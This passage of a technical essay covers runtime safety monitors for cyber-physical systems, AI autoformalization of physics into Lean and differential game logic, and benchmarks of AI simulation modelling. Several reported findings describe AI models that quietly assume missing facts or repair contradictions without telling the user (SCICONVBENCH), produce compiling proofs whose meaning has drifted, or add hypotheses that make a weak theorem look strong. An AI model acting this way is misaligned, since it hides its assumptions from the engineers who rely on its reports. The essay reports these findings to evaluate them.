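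If the system starts in a state that the theorem allows and every pair of measurements passes, the model could have reached the current state, so the specification holds there. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study of driving rules for self-driving cars, describes this as the measured state inheriting the safety proof. It is enough to show that the model has fitted this tank so far, rather than that it fits every tank at all times.

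It would be simpler to monitor the specification directly and raise an alarm when the level exceeds 100 litres, but by then the tank has overflowed. Likewise, a car's monitor has to compare the gap ahead with the stopping distance, since an alarm at the moment of contact is useless. Mitsch and Platzer combine three monitors:

| Monitor | When it runs | What it checks for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | Before a command reaches the valves | The chosen flow obeys the limit |
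| Prediction monitor | Before a command reaches the valves | The tank won't overflow before the next cycle, even if the flow is off by a stated amount |
| Model monitor | At the next measurement | The level changed as the model predicts |

If a check fails, a fallback such as draining the tank takes over. This resembles Simplex, an older design that switches from an experimental controller to a reliable one. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), ModelPlex's monitors, unlike those in Simplex, come with proofs and also check the model of the physics. The everyday controller can then be an unverified program, including one that uses machine learning. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the chain of proofs down to the executable program and tried the result on ordinary robot hardware. The proofs do not show that the physical surroundings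 behave as modelled, so the monitors check that during operation.

### After the model has failed

A bad command does no harm because the controller monitor rejects it before it reaches the valves. A failure of the physical model is more serious because the model monitor detects it only after it has had an effect. Suppose the tank contains 95 litres and the controller sets an inflow of 0.5 litres per second, which the limit allows. If a worn valve lets in another 0.1 litres per second, the level after 10 seconds would be 101 litres, so the tank overflows before the model monitor receives the next measurement.

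The prediction monitor is meant to prevent this. If engineers assume that the real flow exceeds the commanded flow by at most 0.1 litres per second, the monitor allows an inflow of only 0.4 litres per second, and the tank stays within its limit. But if the valve lets in an extra 0.2 litres per second, the tank still overflows. Mitsch and Platzer state that no guarantee is possible if the real system can deviate from the model without limit between measurements. The method therefore still needs an error bound, but only for one cycle at a time.

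They demonstrated the monitors in a simulation in which the controller ran every 2 seconds. After 4 seconds it chose an unsafe inflow, and the controller monitor replaced the command. Between 12 and 14 seconds, there was a small unexpected inflow. The controller monitor could not detect it because the commands were correct, but the model monitor detected it at the next measurement. The disturbance was small enough for the fallback to keep the tank safe.

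The fallback may depend on the same assumption that has failed. Take the car that keeps a 60 m gap at 20 m/s because its engineers assumed it could brake at 4 m/s². On ice it can brake at perhaps 2 m/s², but no measurement shows this until the car brakes. The monitor then correctly reports that the model is wrong, but the fallback is to brake, which the car is already doing, so it hits the obstacle at 14 m/s (51 km/h). To prevent the crash, the car would have to detect the ice earlier, for example from slight wheel slip.

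### Sensor errors and unmeasured quantities

Real measurements never satisfy x⁺ = x + f·t exactly, so a monitor that required exact equality would constantly raise false alarms. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, adapted the method to sensors with a known maximum error. The monitor accepts two readings if some true values within that error satisfy the model. Because this check is lenient, the controller must choose only actions that are safe for all true values within the error.

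Comparing only consecutive readings can miss a slow drift. Suppose a model assumes that another aircraft flies at constant speed, and the sensor is accurate to within 10 m/s. Two readings of the same speed can then differ by up to 20 m/s. Readings of 200, 208 and 222 m/s pass each comparison, although no single speed fits all three. The first two put the speed between 198 and 210 m/s, and the third requires at least 212 m/s. Mitsch and Platzer's monitor therefore keeps track of the range of speeds that fits all readings so far, and raises an alarm if that range becomes empty.

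The monitor can do the same for some quantities that no sensor measures. A car cannot directly measure the force between its tyres and the road, but it can measure its speed. If the engineers allow the deceleration to differ from the commanded 4 m/s² by up to 0.5 m/s², the speed should fall by between 1.75 and 2.25 m/s in half a second. If it falls by only 1.2 m/s, no permitted force explains the readings.

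All these guarantees assume that the sensors stay within their stated error. A level sensor that always reads 2 litres too low passes the tank's model monitor, because the changes in level it reports are still correct. The controller will then fill the tank to 102 litres while every check succeeds. Installing a second sensor of a different kind would reveal the fault.

### What it costs, and where the judgment goes

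Safety margins use up resources such as road capacity. If every car leaves its full stopping distance to the car ahead, a lane at 20 m/s carries about 1,100 cars per hour with the 60 m gap, but only about 630 with the 110 m gap that is also safe on ice. A monitor with a narrow tolerance triggers the fallback too often, and a car that brakes hard for no reason endangers the cars behind it. Widening the tolerance reduces these false alarms but delays the detection of real failures.

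Some machines have no simple safe state. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a nuclear reactor still produces about 6% of its full-power heat just after shutdown, so shutting it down is safe only if the cooling works. People also have to build and maintain a system as its designers intended. After the Baltimore bridge collapse, Omohundro asked why the ship had no anchor that drops automatically when the power fails. A sceptic answered that a safe design is only one step, because managers may cut features, shipyards may depart from the plans and crews may ignore the manual.

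Where this approach works, it greatly reduces the need for judgment. Chip engineers choose a noise margin once, and millions of programmers can rely on it without knowing that it exists. The remaining work is often mathematical. Even for chips, engineers usually prove only parts of a design correct and test the whole by simulation. In one case published in 2023, the proof for a division circuit took 7.5 hours of computing. For systems like these, the rival view that missing proofs are the bottleneck looks much stronger, and cheap AI-written proofs should help.

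Monitoring still requires judgment, because someone has to choose the variables, the tolerances and the fallback. In the stopping car theorem, the distance d to the obstacle is constant. If the engineers monitor d, the monitor detects when the obstacle moves. If they leave it out because they never thought of moving obstacles, every check can pass until the car crashes. A monitor can therefore reveal a false assumption about something it measures, but it has the same omissions as the model it was built from.

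Engineers can change little about human bodies, ecosystems or crowds, but they can sometimes control how a system comes into contact with them. Many metro systems have doors along the platform edge, so a proof about their trains doesn't have to predict where passengers will walk, though engineers can't fence off every city street this way. Omohundro suggests a similar control for DNA synthesis machines, which would make only sequences that carry a digital signature from an authorised body, and would erase their cryptographic keys if anyone tampered with them. A proof about such a machine would concern locks and signatures, which engineers can design to fit a simple model, but the people who sign would still need biology to decide which sequences to approve.

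## How well AI formalizes physics that is already simplified

Textbook authors typically simplify a physics problem before posing it. They decide what to leave out and where the system ends, for example by specifying that a point moves at constant velocity or that a surface has no friction. An autoformalizer, an AI system that puts such a problem into a formal language, then only has to translate it. Tests on textbook problems therefore measure how well it translates. Choosing a model is harder and is tested separately.

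### Twenty problems about motion

*Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) tested three OpenAI models on 20 difficult undergraduate problems in kinematics, the description of motion without regard to its causes. The models had to write each problem in differential game logic, which Cleaveland and colleagues used for ACAS X. In this logic, two players called Angel and Demon make the choices that a description leaves open, such as how long a phase of the motion lasts. Angel tries to reach a goal, and Demon tries to prevent it. Demon can represent a gust of wind or a slow controller.

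The test runs in four steps:

1. The AI model receives the problem, a list of common syntax mistakes and up to four solved examples, and writes a formula.
2. KeYmaera X checks the syntax. If it finds an error, the AI model gets a short error message and can try again, up to three times.
3. A checking program works backwards through the game to find exactly which values of the variables let Angel win. It then tests whether this condition is equivalent to the textbook's answer.
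4. The program also checks that enough variables change during the game. This rules out a formula in which nothing moves and the goal is simply the answer.

Kabra and colleagues ran this five times for each problem and counted the best result. The reasoning model o3 succeeded on 70%, GPT-4.1 on 45% and GPT-4o on 20%. Without the solved examples, GPT-4o failed on all 20 problems.

Counting the best of five attempts makes sense when a program can pick out the correct one. Here a program could, because someone had already solved every problem. An engineer modelling a new robot has no answer to compare the attempts with and would have to read all five to find the good one.

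### What the mean-velocity problem leaves unsaid

One of their examples concerns a point that covers half of its route at velocity v₀. It covers the other half at v₁ for half of the remaining time and at v₂ for the rest. The question is its mean velocity. If the route has length d, the first half takes d/(2v₀). The point averages (v₁ + v₂)/2 over the second half, which therefore takes d/(v₁ + v₂). Dividing d by the total time gives

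2v₀(v₁ + v₂)/(2v₀ + v₁ + v₂).

For velocities of 10, 20 and 40 m/s, the mean is 15 m/s.

Kabra and colleagues reworded their problems to describe a situation instead of asking for a number. In the new wording of this problem, a second object makes the same trip in the same time at a constant velocity, and Angel wins if both objects end up at the same place. Adding the second object is a small modelling step that people took before the AI saw the problem.

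A draft of the formal model let Angel decide how long each phase lasts and defined half the distance as whatever the point had covered by the end of the first phase. Angel could therefore end every phase immediately, leaving both objects where they started, and win whatever the mean velocity was supposed to be. The checking program exposed this loophole because the winning condition came out as "always" instead of the textbook's formula. The correction changes one line to fix the distance in advance and test whether the point has covered half of it.

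The corrected model still did not match the textbook's answer, but this time the formal comparison revealed assumptions that the textbook does not state. The answer is right only if the distance is not zero and both v₀ and v₁ + v₂ are positive. If v₂ = −v₁, for instance, the point never completes the second half of the route, but the formula gives a mean velocity of zero.

In the reworded problem, the object starts from rest and then travels at v₀ from the first instant, which no real object can do. The textbook's answer contains the same idealization, so comparing the two could not reveal it.

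### Six problems that no model solved

No AI model got a confirmed success on the remaining six problems. o3's best attempts may well be correct, but they were too complicated for the checking program, which timed out after three minutes or reached an expression it could not process. Two problems ask for an optimum, such as the launch angle that makes a boat drift least. Angel and Demon then compete to find the better angle, which multiplies the number of possible sequences of events. In another problem, the acceleration varies with time, so the equations take a lot of computation to solve symbolically.

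Part of the difficulty comes from how one writes the problem down. Three drones start at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and each flies directly towards the next at speed v. In ordinary x and y coordinates, a drone's direction depends on its distance from the next drone, which introduces a square root that the program cannot handle. But by symmetry the drones always form an equilateral triangle, and each one's velocity makes an angle of 30° with the line to the centre. The distance r to the centre therefore shrinks at a constant rate,

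r′ = −(√3/2)v.

If the sides of the triangle initially have length a, r starts at a/√3 and the drones collide after 2a/(3v). With sides of 30 m and a speed of 10 m/s, that is 2 seconds. Choosing r as the variable gives an easy equation, while choosing x and y gives one the checker can't handle, although both describe the same flight.

Kabra and colleagues expect the six problems to require both stronger solvers and AI models that choose better variables. I count both as mathematics rather than judgment about the physical world, because the choice between the two sets of coordinates doesn't depend on any fact about real drones. AI is also making progress on proofs in this logic. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) uses language models to prove theorems in KeYmaera X, and its system handled five case studies without being adjusted for each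 one.

### Code that compiles but means something else

Meadows, Zhang and Freitas (2026) studied harder physics in *FormalScience*. They took 200 university problems with worked solutions, mostly from quantum mechanics and electromagnetism, and had GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 write them in Lean. The models revised the code until it compiled, then assessed whether it still matched the problem, and a physicist decided whether to ask for another revision. One physicist finished all 200 within a month for about $50.

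All the resulting code compiles, but another model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged that only 72% of the formal statements preserved the logic of the original. Meadows and colleagues call it semantic drift when code is valid but no longer means what the problem meant.

One example involves a quantum state |Ψ⟩, a vector in a space that may have infinitely many dimensions, but the Lean code declares Ψ to be a single complex number. Lean then verifies essentially that a complex number times its conjugate equals its squared magnitude, which is true but involves no quantum mechanics. More than three quarters of the quantum proofs similarly replaced the physicist's objects with simpler ones.

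Doing the same to operators, which represent measurable quantities, can be worse. The position operator x and the momentum operator p satisfy xp − px = iħ, where ħ is a positive constant, and the uncertainty principle follows from this rule. If x and p are complex numbers, xp − px is always zero. Declaring them as numbers and then adding the quantum rule as a hypothesis therefore amounts to assuming that zero equals iħ, a contradiction from which Lean will accept a proof of any statement.

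In about a quarter of the 200 cases, the code skipped the calculation the problem was about. One problem requires an integral that gives the energy of an electric charge, but Lean verified only that x − 0 = x. Some departures were harmless or even useful. About a third of the proofs reached the right conclusion by a different route, and about a quarter stated conditions that the textbook had left out, such as a nonzero denominator.

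Meadows and colleagues also tested how well AI models translate the statements without a physicist. The table shows some of the results, with the physicist's version in the last row.

| System | Code compiles | Logic preserved, according to GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Kimina-7B, one attempt | 51.5% | 10.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, one attempt | 4.5% | 73% |
| GPT-5.1, one attempt | 14.5% | 76.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, repeated corrections | 31% | 72.5% |
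| GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, with a physicist | 100% | 72% |

Across all the systems, they found a correlation of about zero between how often the code compiled and how well it kept its meaning. They describe this as a trade-off, but a correlation of zero only means that one figure doesn't help predict the other. With 14 combinations of AI model and method, they could also have missed a moderate correlation. Comparing the rows for GPT-5.1 is more informative, because the share of code that compiled rose from 14.5% to 100% with no improvement in meaning.

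The 72% is a rough figure. When a smaller AI model judged the same one-attempt translations by GPT-5.1, it rated the logic as preserved in 28% of them, compared with 76.5% for the other judge. Both judges rated GPT-5.1 above the other models, so they probably detect some real difference in quality, but their ratings don't show how many of the 200 statements a physicist would accept.

### How much of the drift is missing mathematics?

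Meadows and colleagues blame the drift mainly on Lean, which does not directly support vector calculus or the notation physicists use for quantum states. When an AI model can't find the right object in the library, it writes something similar that compiles. GPT-4.1-mini rated formalizations of mathematics problems higher, judging that the logic was preserved in between 77.5% and 98% of cases across six collections. This supports the rival view that missing formal mathematics is the main obstacle.

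But missing notation does not explain everything. Mathlib already contains complex vectors and their inner products, which *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (Tooby-Smith, 2026) used to represent the Higgs field. A finite-dimensional quantum state could therefore have stayed a vector. States that describe a particle's position need more theory because position varies continuously.

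*AxQM* (2026) presents a Lean library of finite-dimensional quantum mechanics, which AI agents built from a standard textbook on quantum information. One of the paper's four authors checked the formal statements against the textbook.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Lean4Physics*, directly measured how much PhysLib, a library of physical units and laws (not the community's Physlib), helps AI prove physics statements. People wrote 200 statements in Lean, with one expert formalizing each and at least two others checking it, and the AI had to supply only the proofs. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, proved 39.5% of the statements within 16 attempts each with the library and 7.5% without it. Across eight models, the library raised the share of statements proved by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

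That is good evidence that libraries help, though the statements use the library's own vocabulary, so a model without the library faced unfamiliar terms. The test also shows how much of the physics a formal statement can already contain. In one problem, an object's position is 3t² − 2t, and the task is to prove that its acceleration is 6 m/s² and its initial velocity is −2 m/s. The formal statement includes the law for constant acceleration, that position equals ½at² + v₀t, so the prover only has to match the coefficients.

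The 2025 scores are out of date, and current AI models would probably prove many more of the 200 statements. Krippendorf and colleagues cite a system, AxiomProver, that earned full marks on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in Lean, and Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was a far larger undertaking. The test does not measure whether AI models would write the statements as well as the experts did.

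### An error that survived for twenty years

Formal mathematics can also expose mistakes in work whose model nobody disputes, as it did with the 2006 stability condition for the two-Higgs-doublet model. This model adds a second Higgs field to the Standard Model. Its potential V assigns an energy to every combination of values of the two fields, and the model is stable only if V never falls below some fixed number c. Tooby-Smith set out to add the standard results to Physlib and started with the 2006 paper because it was mathematical in style and seemed unlikely to contain errors.

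With suitable variables, the potential takes the form

V = K J₂(k) + K² J₄(k).

Here K is a positive number that measures the overall strength of the fields, and k is a vector of length at most 1 that describes their relation to each other. The 2006 paper claimed that V has a lower bound exactly when, for every k, either J₄(k) is positive, or J₄(k) is zero and J₂(k) is not negative. These conditions guarantee a lower bound for each k separately, because the K² term dominates when K is large unless J₄(k) is zero. But stability requires one lower bound that works for every k, and the separate bounds may decrease without limit.

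Tooby-Smith found a potential for which this happens. In it, J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)². J₄ is zero only when k₁ = 1. Since k has length at most 1, k₂ must then be zero, so the 2006 condition holds. Now let k₁ = cos t and k₂ = −sin t for a small positive t. The lowest value that V reaches as K varies is

−J₂²/(4J₄) = −sin² t/(4(1 − cos t)²).

This is about −100 for t = 0.1 and about −10,000 for t = 0.01. It falls without limit as t approaches zero, so the potential has no lower bound.

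A proof in Lean confirms that this potential is unstable and that it meets the 2006 condition. Tooby-Smith also proved a corrected condition, and believes the error is the first non-trivial one found in a physics paper through formalization. The error should have little effect on later research, because it concerns only potentials on the border between stable and unstable, and many authors use a simpler criterion that it does not affect.

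The definition of stability and the formula for the potential were both right, so the mistake was in the mathematics and not in the choice of model. This supports the rival view to some extent, because experts had agreed on a model for decades and still lacked a correct theorem about it. Finding the mistake also took a person who wrote and checked the definitions, without extensive use of AI. AI systems can now find similar gaps in pure mathematics. *Beyond the Library* (2026) presents one, Theo, that found a gap in a published proof by checking every step against the paper's literal definitions.

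### From single statements to whole theories

Most of these tests ask the AI to formalize only the top layer of a theory, after people have built the layers below. *Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He and colleagues, 2026) divides a formal theory into four layers, each building on the ones before it. In geometry, the first contains points and axioms, the second defines angles and triangles, the third adds notation and useful lemmas, and the fourth states theorems such as Pythagoras's. Min and colleagues report that the best method correctly translated 71.4% of the statements in the top layer once people had built the other three. They wrote in April 2026 that no method attempted the lower layers.

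Progress is also hard to measure. An AI's translation can be compared with an expert's, but experts make mistakes. Researchers later corrected 118 of the human-written formalizations in ProofNet, a widely used collection of 371 mathematics problems. It is also hard to decide whether two formal statements mean the same thing. If a program may use all of mathematics to prove them equivalent, then any two theorems count as equivalent, and 1 + 1 = 2 would be a correct translation of Fermat's Last Theorem. One program avoids this by allowing only routine simplifications. When it classifies two statements as equivalent, it is right 98% of the time, but it identifies only 48% of equivalent pairs. Many researchers, including Meadows and colleagues, therefore use another AI model as the judge.

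AI agents started on the lower layers soon afterwards. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) describes an agent that worked through a textbook on differential equations whose subject is almost entirely absent from Mathlib. This matters for safety proofs because most engineering simulations rely on numerical methods for such equations. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), agents put a whole logic textbook into Lean. Human experts still spent about six months of working time on it, raised more than 600 issues, and rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems themselves.

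The division of labour between people and AI was clearer in *Vertex Operator Algebras in Lean* (2026), which covers an area of algebra that physicists use in string theory. Agents running recent Claude and OpenAI models wrote all the Lean code. The authors chose the targets, definitions and conventions, and had other AI models review every main result. When a review found that a statement claimed too much, the authors corrected or narrowed it.

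### Writing proofs and choosing definitions

This pattern fits the October 2026 assessment by Krippendorf and colleagues, who find AI weaker at definitions than at proofs, and weakest at designing a library in which many definitions have to work together. A prover can handle one statement at a time, but a good definition has to work for theorems that nobody has written yet. Typical failures are definitions that cover only a special case and extra assumptions that make the proof easier. They say that AI's definitions are steadily improving, and they expect the field to change as much in 2027 as it has since mid-2025. Their assessment rests on experience with such projects rather than on a controlled comparison, but the experts' rewriting of the logic textbook suggests the same.

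The extra assumption is the more worrying failure for a safety proof. *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026), on formalizing a probability textbook, warns that an assumption can hide the difficult part of an argument, and that a helper lemma may assume what it should prove. In a proof about the stopping car, an AI might add the hypothesis that the car's speed is zero by the time it reaches the obstacle. The theorem would compile, and could still be named as if it proved that the car always stops in time.

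Krippendorf and colleagues suggest using AI against this problem as well, because it is good at producing many small theorems that would fail if a definition were wrong. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) uses another safeguard for olympiad physics problems. An AI agent first separates the physical laws, the given values and the claim to prove, then writes them in Lean with their physical dimensions. A reviewer compares the result with the original problem and rejects it if a law is missing or if the statement assumes its own answer. Nobody can change the statement once it passes, so the prover can't weaken the claim to make it easier to prove.

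These safeguards work because there is a problem text to check the translation against. If the problem gives a car's braking deceleration as 8 m/s², a faithful translation uses that value, and the reviewer should accept it even if the road is wet.

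## How well people and AI systems choose the simplifications

Outside textbooks, modellers have to choose the simplifications themselves. Experts often disagree about these choices, so AI systems' results mean little unless they are compared with people's.

### Experts predicting blind

In a blind prediction exercise, organisers describe an object and a planned test, and experts submit predictions before seeing any measurements. This prevents them from adjusting a model to match the results, the way the engineer fitted a constant deceleration to a single brake test.

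The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) ran such an exercise with a two-bladed wind turbine, 10 m across, which it had tested in a very large NASA wind tunnel. The tunnel supplied a steady, controlled wind, so modellers did not have to guess the wind conditions. Modellers from nearly twenty organisations received the turbine's dimensions and data on its blade sections. *NREL Unsteady Aerodynamics Experiment in the NASA-Ames Wind Tunnel* (Simms, Schreck and colleagues, 2001) compared their predictions with the measurements.

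| Conditions | Predicted power, relative to measured | Predicted bending force on the blades, relative to measured |
|---|---|---|
| Turbine facing the wind, no stall | 25% to 175% | 85% to 150% |
| Higher wind speeds, blades stalled | 30% to 275% | 60% to 125% |

A blade stalls when the air separates from its surface. Most of the programs divided the blade into sections and took each section's lift from tables of measurements on non-rotating sections. Rotation delays stall near the hub, so a real blade can produce more lift there than the tables give. Modellers corrected for this in different ways. The wide disagreement without stall is more surprising. Many of these programs used the same basic method, so part of the spread probably came from the input data and how each group applied the method. The lowest force prediction in stall is the most worrying for safety, because the real force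 was 1.7 times as large.

Earthquake engineers held a similar contest in 2010, described in *Concrete Column Blind Prediction Contest 2010* (Terzic, Schoettler and colleagues, 2015). They placed a concrete bridge column, 7.3 m tall and carrying a block of about 236 tonnes, on a table that reproduced six earthquake motions in turn. The 41 teams had the same drawings, material tests and recorded motions, but they chose different ways to represent the damping, the steel and the spread of damage along the column. Averaged over the six motions, the standard deviation of their predictions was 39% of the mean for the largest displacement and 48% for the largest acceleration. The median prediction was off by 5% to 35% for displacement and by 25% to 118% for acceleration, so averaging the experts' predictions would not have removed the error.

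In *The second Sandia Fracture Challenge* (Boyce and colleagues, 2016), 14 teams predicted how a titanium sheet with notches and holes would tear. The organisers said the main shortcomings included inconsistent boundary conditions and neglect of the heat generated when the sheet tore quickly.

Organisers of these exercises choose behaviour that is hard to predict, so engineers don't necessarily misjudge ordinary beams by such margins. Design codes and safety factors also protect ordinary structures from a single modeller's mistake. But when a problem falls outside established practice, experts with the same information can produce very different models, so agreement with one expert is a weak test of an AI system.

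### The Sleipner A platform

A modelling choice can also introduce an error larger than the safety factors allow for. In August 1991, the concrete base of the Sleipner A gas platform sank in a Norwegian fjord while engineers were lowering it in the water for a test. Nobody died, but the base was destroyed, and the total economic loss was about $700 million.

The base was a cluster of tall hollow cells. Where three cells met, they left a small triangular shaft open to the sea, and its walls had to withstand the water pressure. Engineers calculated the forces in these walls with the finite element method, which divides a structure into small pieces and solves simplified equations for each. The pieces near the shafts were too large and badly shaped, so the program underestimated the shear force in the walls by 47%. The designers made the walls too thin and reinforced them poorly, and one wall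 failed under about 65 m of water. A more careful calculation after the accident predicted failure at 62 m.

The equations were suitable, so this was a numerical error rather than a model-form error. A rigorous bound on the error in the shear force would have exposed it, which partly supports the view that missing mathematics is the bottleneck. A rough hand calculation would have too, because the walls on either side of a gap must carry the whole load on it. The engineers' program gave precise answers, but they did not check whether its simplifications suited these walls.

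### Asking about a missing fact or assuming it

People who request a simulation often leave out essential information. *SCICONVBENCH* (Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured whether AI models ask for it, as a careful engineer would, or pick a plausible value without saying so.

They define a complete simulation task by nine parts: objective, geometry, governing physics, material properties, boundary conditions, initial conditions, numerical settings, requested outputs and software settings. They turned complete tasks in fluid mechanics, solid mechanics, materials science and differential equations into 1,142 flawed requests. About half lack one or more facts, and the others contain conflicting facts.

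The AI model may ask one question per turn and must deliver a final specification within 11 turns. A second AI model plays the user and answers from the complete task. A third checks whether the final specification settles every planted flaw, whether it preserves what the user wanted, and whether the first model raised each flaw with the user. Somasekharan and colleagues use the term "silent resolution" for a specification that passes only the first two checks, meaning the first model guessed correctly without telling the user about every flaw.

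The table gives the best of five AI models in each field. A request counts only if the model raised and correctly settled every flaw.

| Field | Missing facts | Conflicting facts |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid mechanics | 28.5% (GPT-5.2) | 65.2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Solid mechanics | 43.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 91.8% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Materials science | 66.2% (GPT-5.2) | 61.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Differential equations | 72.1% (GPT-5.2) | 86.3% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

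The paper's abstract gives a higher figure for missing facts in fluid mechanics, 52.7%, but its discussion reports that number as GPT-5.2's rate without naming a field. In the detailed results for fluids, 28.5% of missing facts were settled by asking. The best model settled only 49.7% even when silent guesses are counted.

Conflicts are easier to notice than missing facts because both conflicting statements are in the request. The models also stopped asking questions early. Half of their conversations lasted four turns or fewer, although a request could contain up to ten flaws.

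### How often the assumptions are silent

When facts were missing, the share of requests with a correct final specification was on average 8.2 percentage points higher than the share settled by asking; when facts conflicted, the average gap was 14.7 points. In the most extreme case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 silently repaired 31.5% of the contradictory requests about differential equations and raised none of the contradictions with the user.

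These figures understate the problem, because a silent guess that turns out wrong counts as an ordinary failure. A better measure is the share of missing facts that a model never mentioned, which in fluid mechanics was 34% for GPT-5.2, 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 64% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Somasekharan and colleagues also scored each flaw separately. The ranges below run from the worst to the best of the five models. As before, a flaw counts only if the model raised it with the user.

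| Part of the task | Missing | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary and initial conditions | 31–50% | 37–82% |
| Governing physics | 24–54% | 33–78% |
| Geometry | 41–55% | 33–93% |
| Material properties | 24–45% | 18–64% |
| Numerical settings | 6–19% | 50–88% |

Even the best model therefore failed to settle about half of the missing boundary and initial conditions by asking. In the earlier steel bar example, such an omission could change the buckling load by a factor of up to 16. If a request lacks three facts and the model has an independent 50% chance of settling each, it settles all three only one time in eight. The low scores for numerical settings are less worrying where a standard default exists, but Sleipner A shows that these settings can matter just as much as boundary and initial conditions.

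One request required Gemini 2.5 Pro to specify a simulation of an L-shaped plate with some edges clamped and a force on another, but omitted the conditions at the inner edges of the L. Its questions covered the direction of gravity and the layout of the mesh but not the inner edges, which it specified as free. This matched the hidden answer, but it would have been wrong if the plate had been welded to something along those edges.

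The same model did much better on a problem about water flowing through a channel at 6 m/s and a depth of 0.4 m. The water undergoes a hydraulic jump, an abrupt rise in level like the ring that forms around a tap's jet in a sink. The request was to calculate the new depth from Bernoulli's equation, which assumes that no energy is lost. The model pointed out that a jump loses a lot of energy and asked how to proceed, and the simulated user told it to balance momentum instead. This gives a depth of 1.5 m, whereas Bernoulli's equation gives about 2.2 m. Nothing in the wording of the request was contradictory, so the model had to know where the idealization stops being valid.

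The scores may overstate how often the models would ask in ordinary use, because the instructions told them to look for missing and contradictory information, and most users would not. All five models are older than the current generation, though, and newer ones may ask more. The judge's verdict on whether a model had raised the flaws matched a human rater's in only 71% of 80 sampled cases. Somasekharan and colleagues have not yet tested people on the same requests, so nobody knows how often a human engineer would have asked.

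### Modelling contests for graduate students

Contest problems take more than completing a request, since contestants must build the model themselves. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 97 problems for *How Far Are We?* from a Chinese modelling contest for postgraduates, in which about 1% to 1.5% of participants win a gold medal. In one problem, contestants must track manoeuvring targets using readings from several radars.

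The study tested Qwen2.5 models of several sizes, a large Qwen3 model, two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's o4-mini. An AI judge scored each report stage by stage against criteria written for its problem and checked by experts. The AI models came close to expert level at identifying and framing the problem. They typically scored 4 to 6 out of 10 for choosing assumptions and for building and solving the mathematical model, and 2 to 3 for writing code and validating the results.

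Scores agreed much more closely with human graders when each problem had its own criteria than when a general checklist was used (0.67 compared with 0.01, where 1 means perfect agreement). With the checklist, most reports scored between 6.5 and 8.5, even if they had obvious defects. Apparently, a judge who has no specific list of what to look for can miss a poor model when the report is well written.

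AI models most often scored low on assumptions because they had not checked them. The next most common reasons were, in order, failing to state when an assumption holds, failing to discuss its effect on the result, hidden idealizations and, last, unrealistic assumptions. The models usually proposed a plausible assumption and then treated it as settled. Liu and colleagues found that later stages rarely corrected such weaknesses, and that larger Qwen2.5 models were better at understanding problems but hardly better at solving and validating them.

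The graders were medal-winning students, but these stage scores include no reports by human teams. "Near expert" therefore refers to a position on a scale that experts approved, not to a comparison with people's work. The results for code are also out of date. In many cases the code was missing or would not run, which an agent can often fix if it can run its programs and read the error messages.

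### Programs that run and buildings that sway too far

Running a program exposes some errors but not others. *Rethinking Scientific Modeling* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on writing programs that simulate buildings in earthquakes. Each of the 128 tasks gives details such as the building's use, its dimensions and the expected strength of the shaking. A model passes the basic measure on a task if at least one of its five programs runs to the end. The strict measure also requires the simulated building to sway at about the right rate and meet engineering rules, such as the limit on how far it may lean.

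| AI model | A program runs | Strict measure |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 4.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 18.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54% | 17.2% |
| GPT-5 | 59% | 12.2% |

The rate of swaying is a useful check because it depends on the building's mass and stiffness. If the mass is right but the simulated building takes 20% too long to sway back and forth, its stiffness is about 31% too low. When Gemini 2.5 Flash's programs ran but broke the engineering rules, it was usually because the building leaned too far.

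Specialised training raised an open model with about 8 billion parameters from under 1% to 75% on the strict measure, far above the much larger general models. The training rewarded programs for running and for matching a reference period, so it trained the model on much of what the test measures. The test's reference periods come from empirical formulas rather than measurements of the buildings, so a high score shows agreement with standard engineering practice. The trained models' strict scores are also slightly higher than their scores for the period alone, which should be impossible if the strict measure includes the period, so the exact percentages should be read with some caution.

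Jiang and colleagues limit their system to simplified two-dimensional concrete frames that return to their original shape after loading, whereas buildings in severe earthquakes crack and deform permanently. The researchers intend the system to assist engineers and say it should not replace expert review in safety-critical work.

### An agent that asks before it builds

*MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) shows how much a better procedure can achieve with one of the same AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent, which runs professional finite element software, first writes a specification and asks about gaps. It then plans the simulation and builds it step by step, checking each step.

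A request to simulate a cube under compression illustrates the first stage. Without that stage, an AI model immediately wrote 193 lines of code for a steel cube 10 mm wide, with its bottom face completely fixed. With that stage, the agent asked about the size, the material and whether the bottom face should be free to spread sideways. The last question matters because a compressed cube bulges, and holding one face in place changes the stresses near it.

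An AI agent attempted six standard problems three times each, and 16 of the 18 runs came within 10% of the published answer. A reviewer checked the work 134 times and corrected it 27 times. All 27 corrections concerned what the model was supposed to represent, such as the direction of a load or the shape shown in a drawing, and none concerned the software. This fits the thesis that choosing the model is the hard part, but the evidence is limited. The reviewer was also an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the agent may have needed no help with the software because it could read the error messages and try again.

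In one failed run, two steps used different units, and the attempted repair damaged the model beyond recovery. In the other, the agent reported a stress of almost exactly the right size but with the wrong sign. This error passed the automatic checks and the review, and only comparison with the published answer revealed it. The sign distinguishes pulling from pushing, which matters because concrete withstands roughly ten times as much pushing as pulling.

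### The newest models and 624 small proofs

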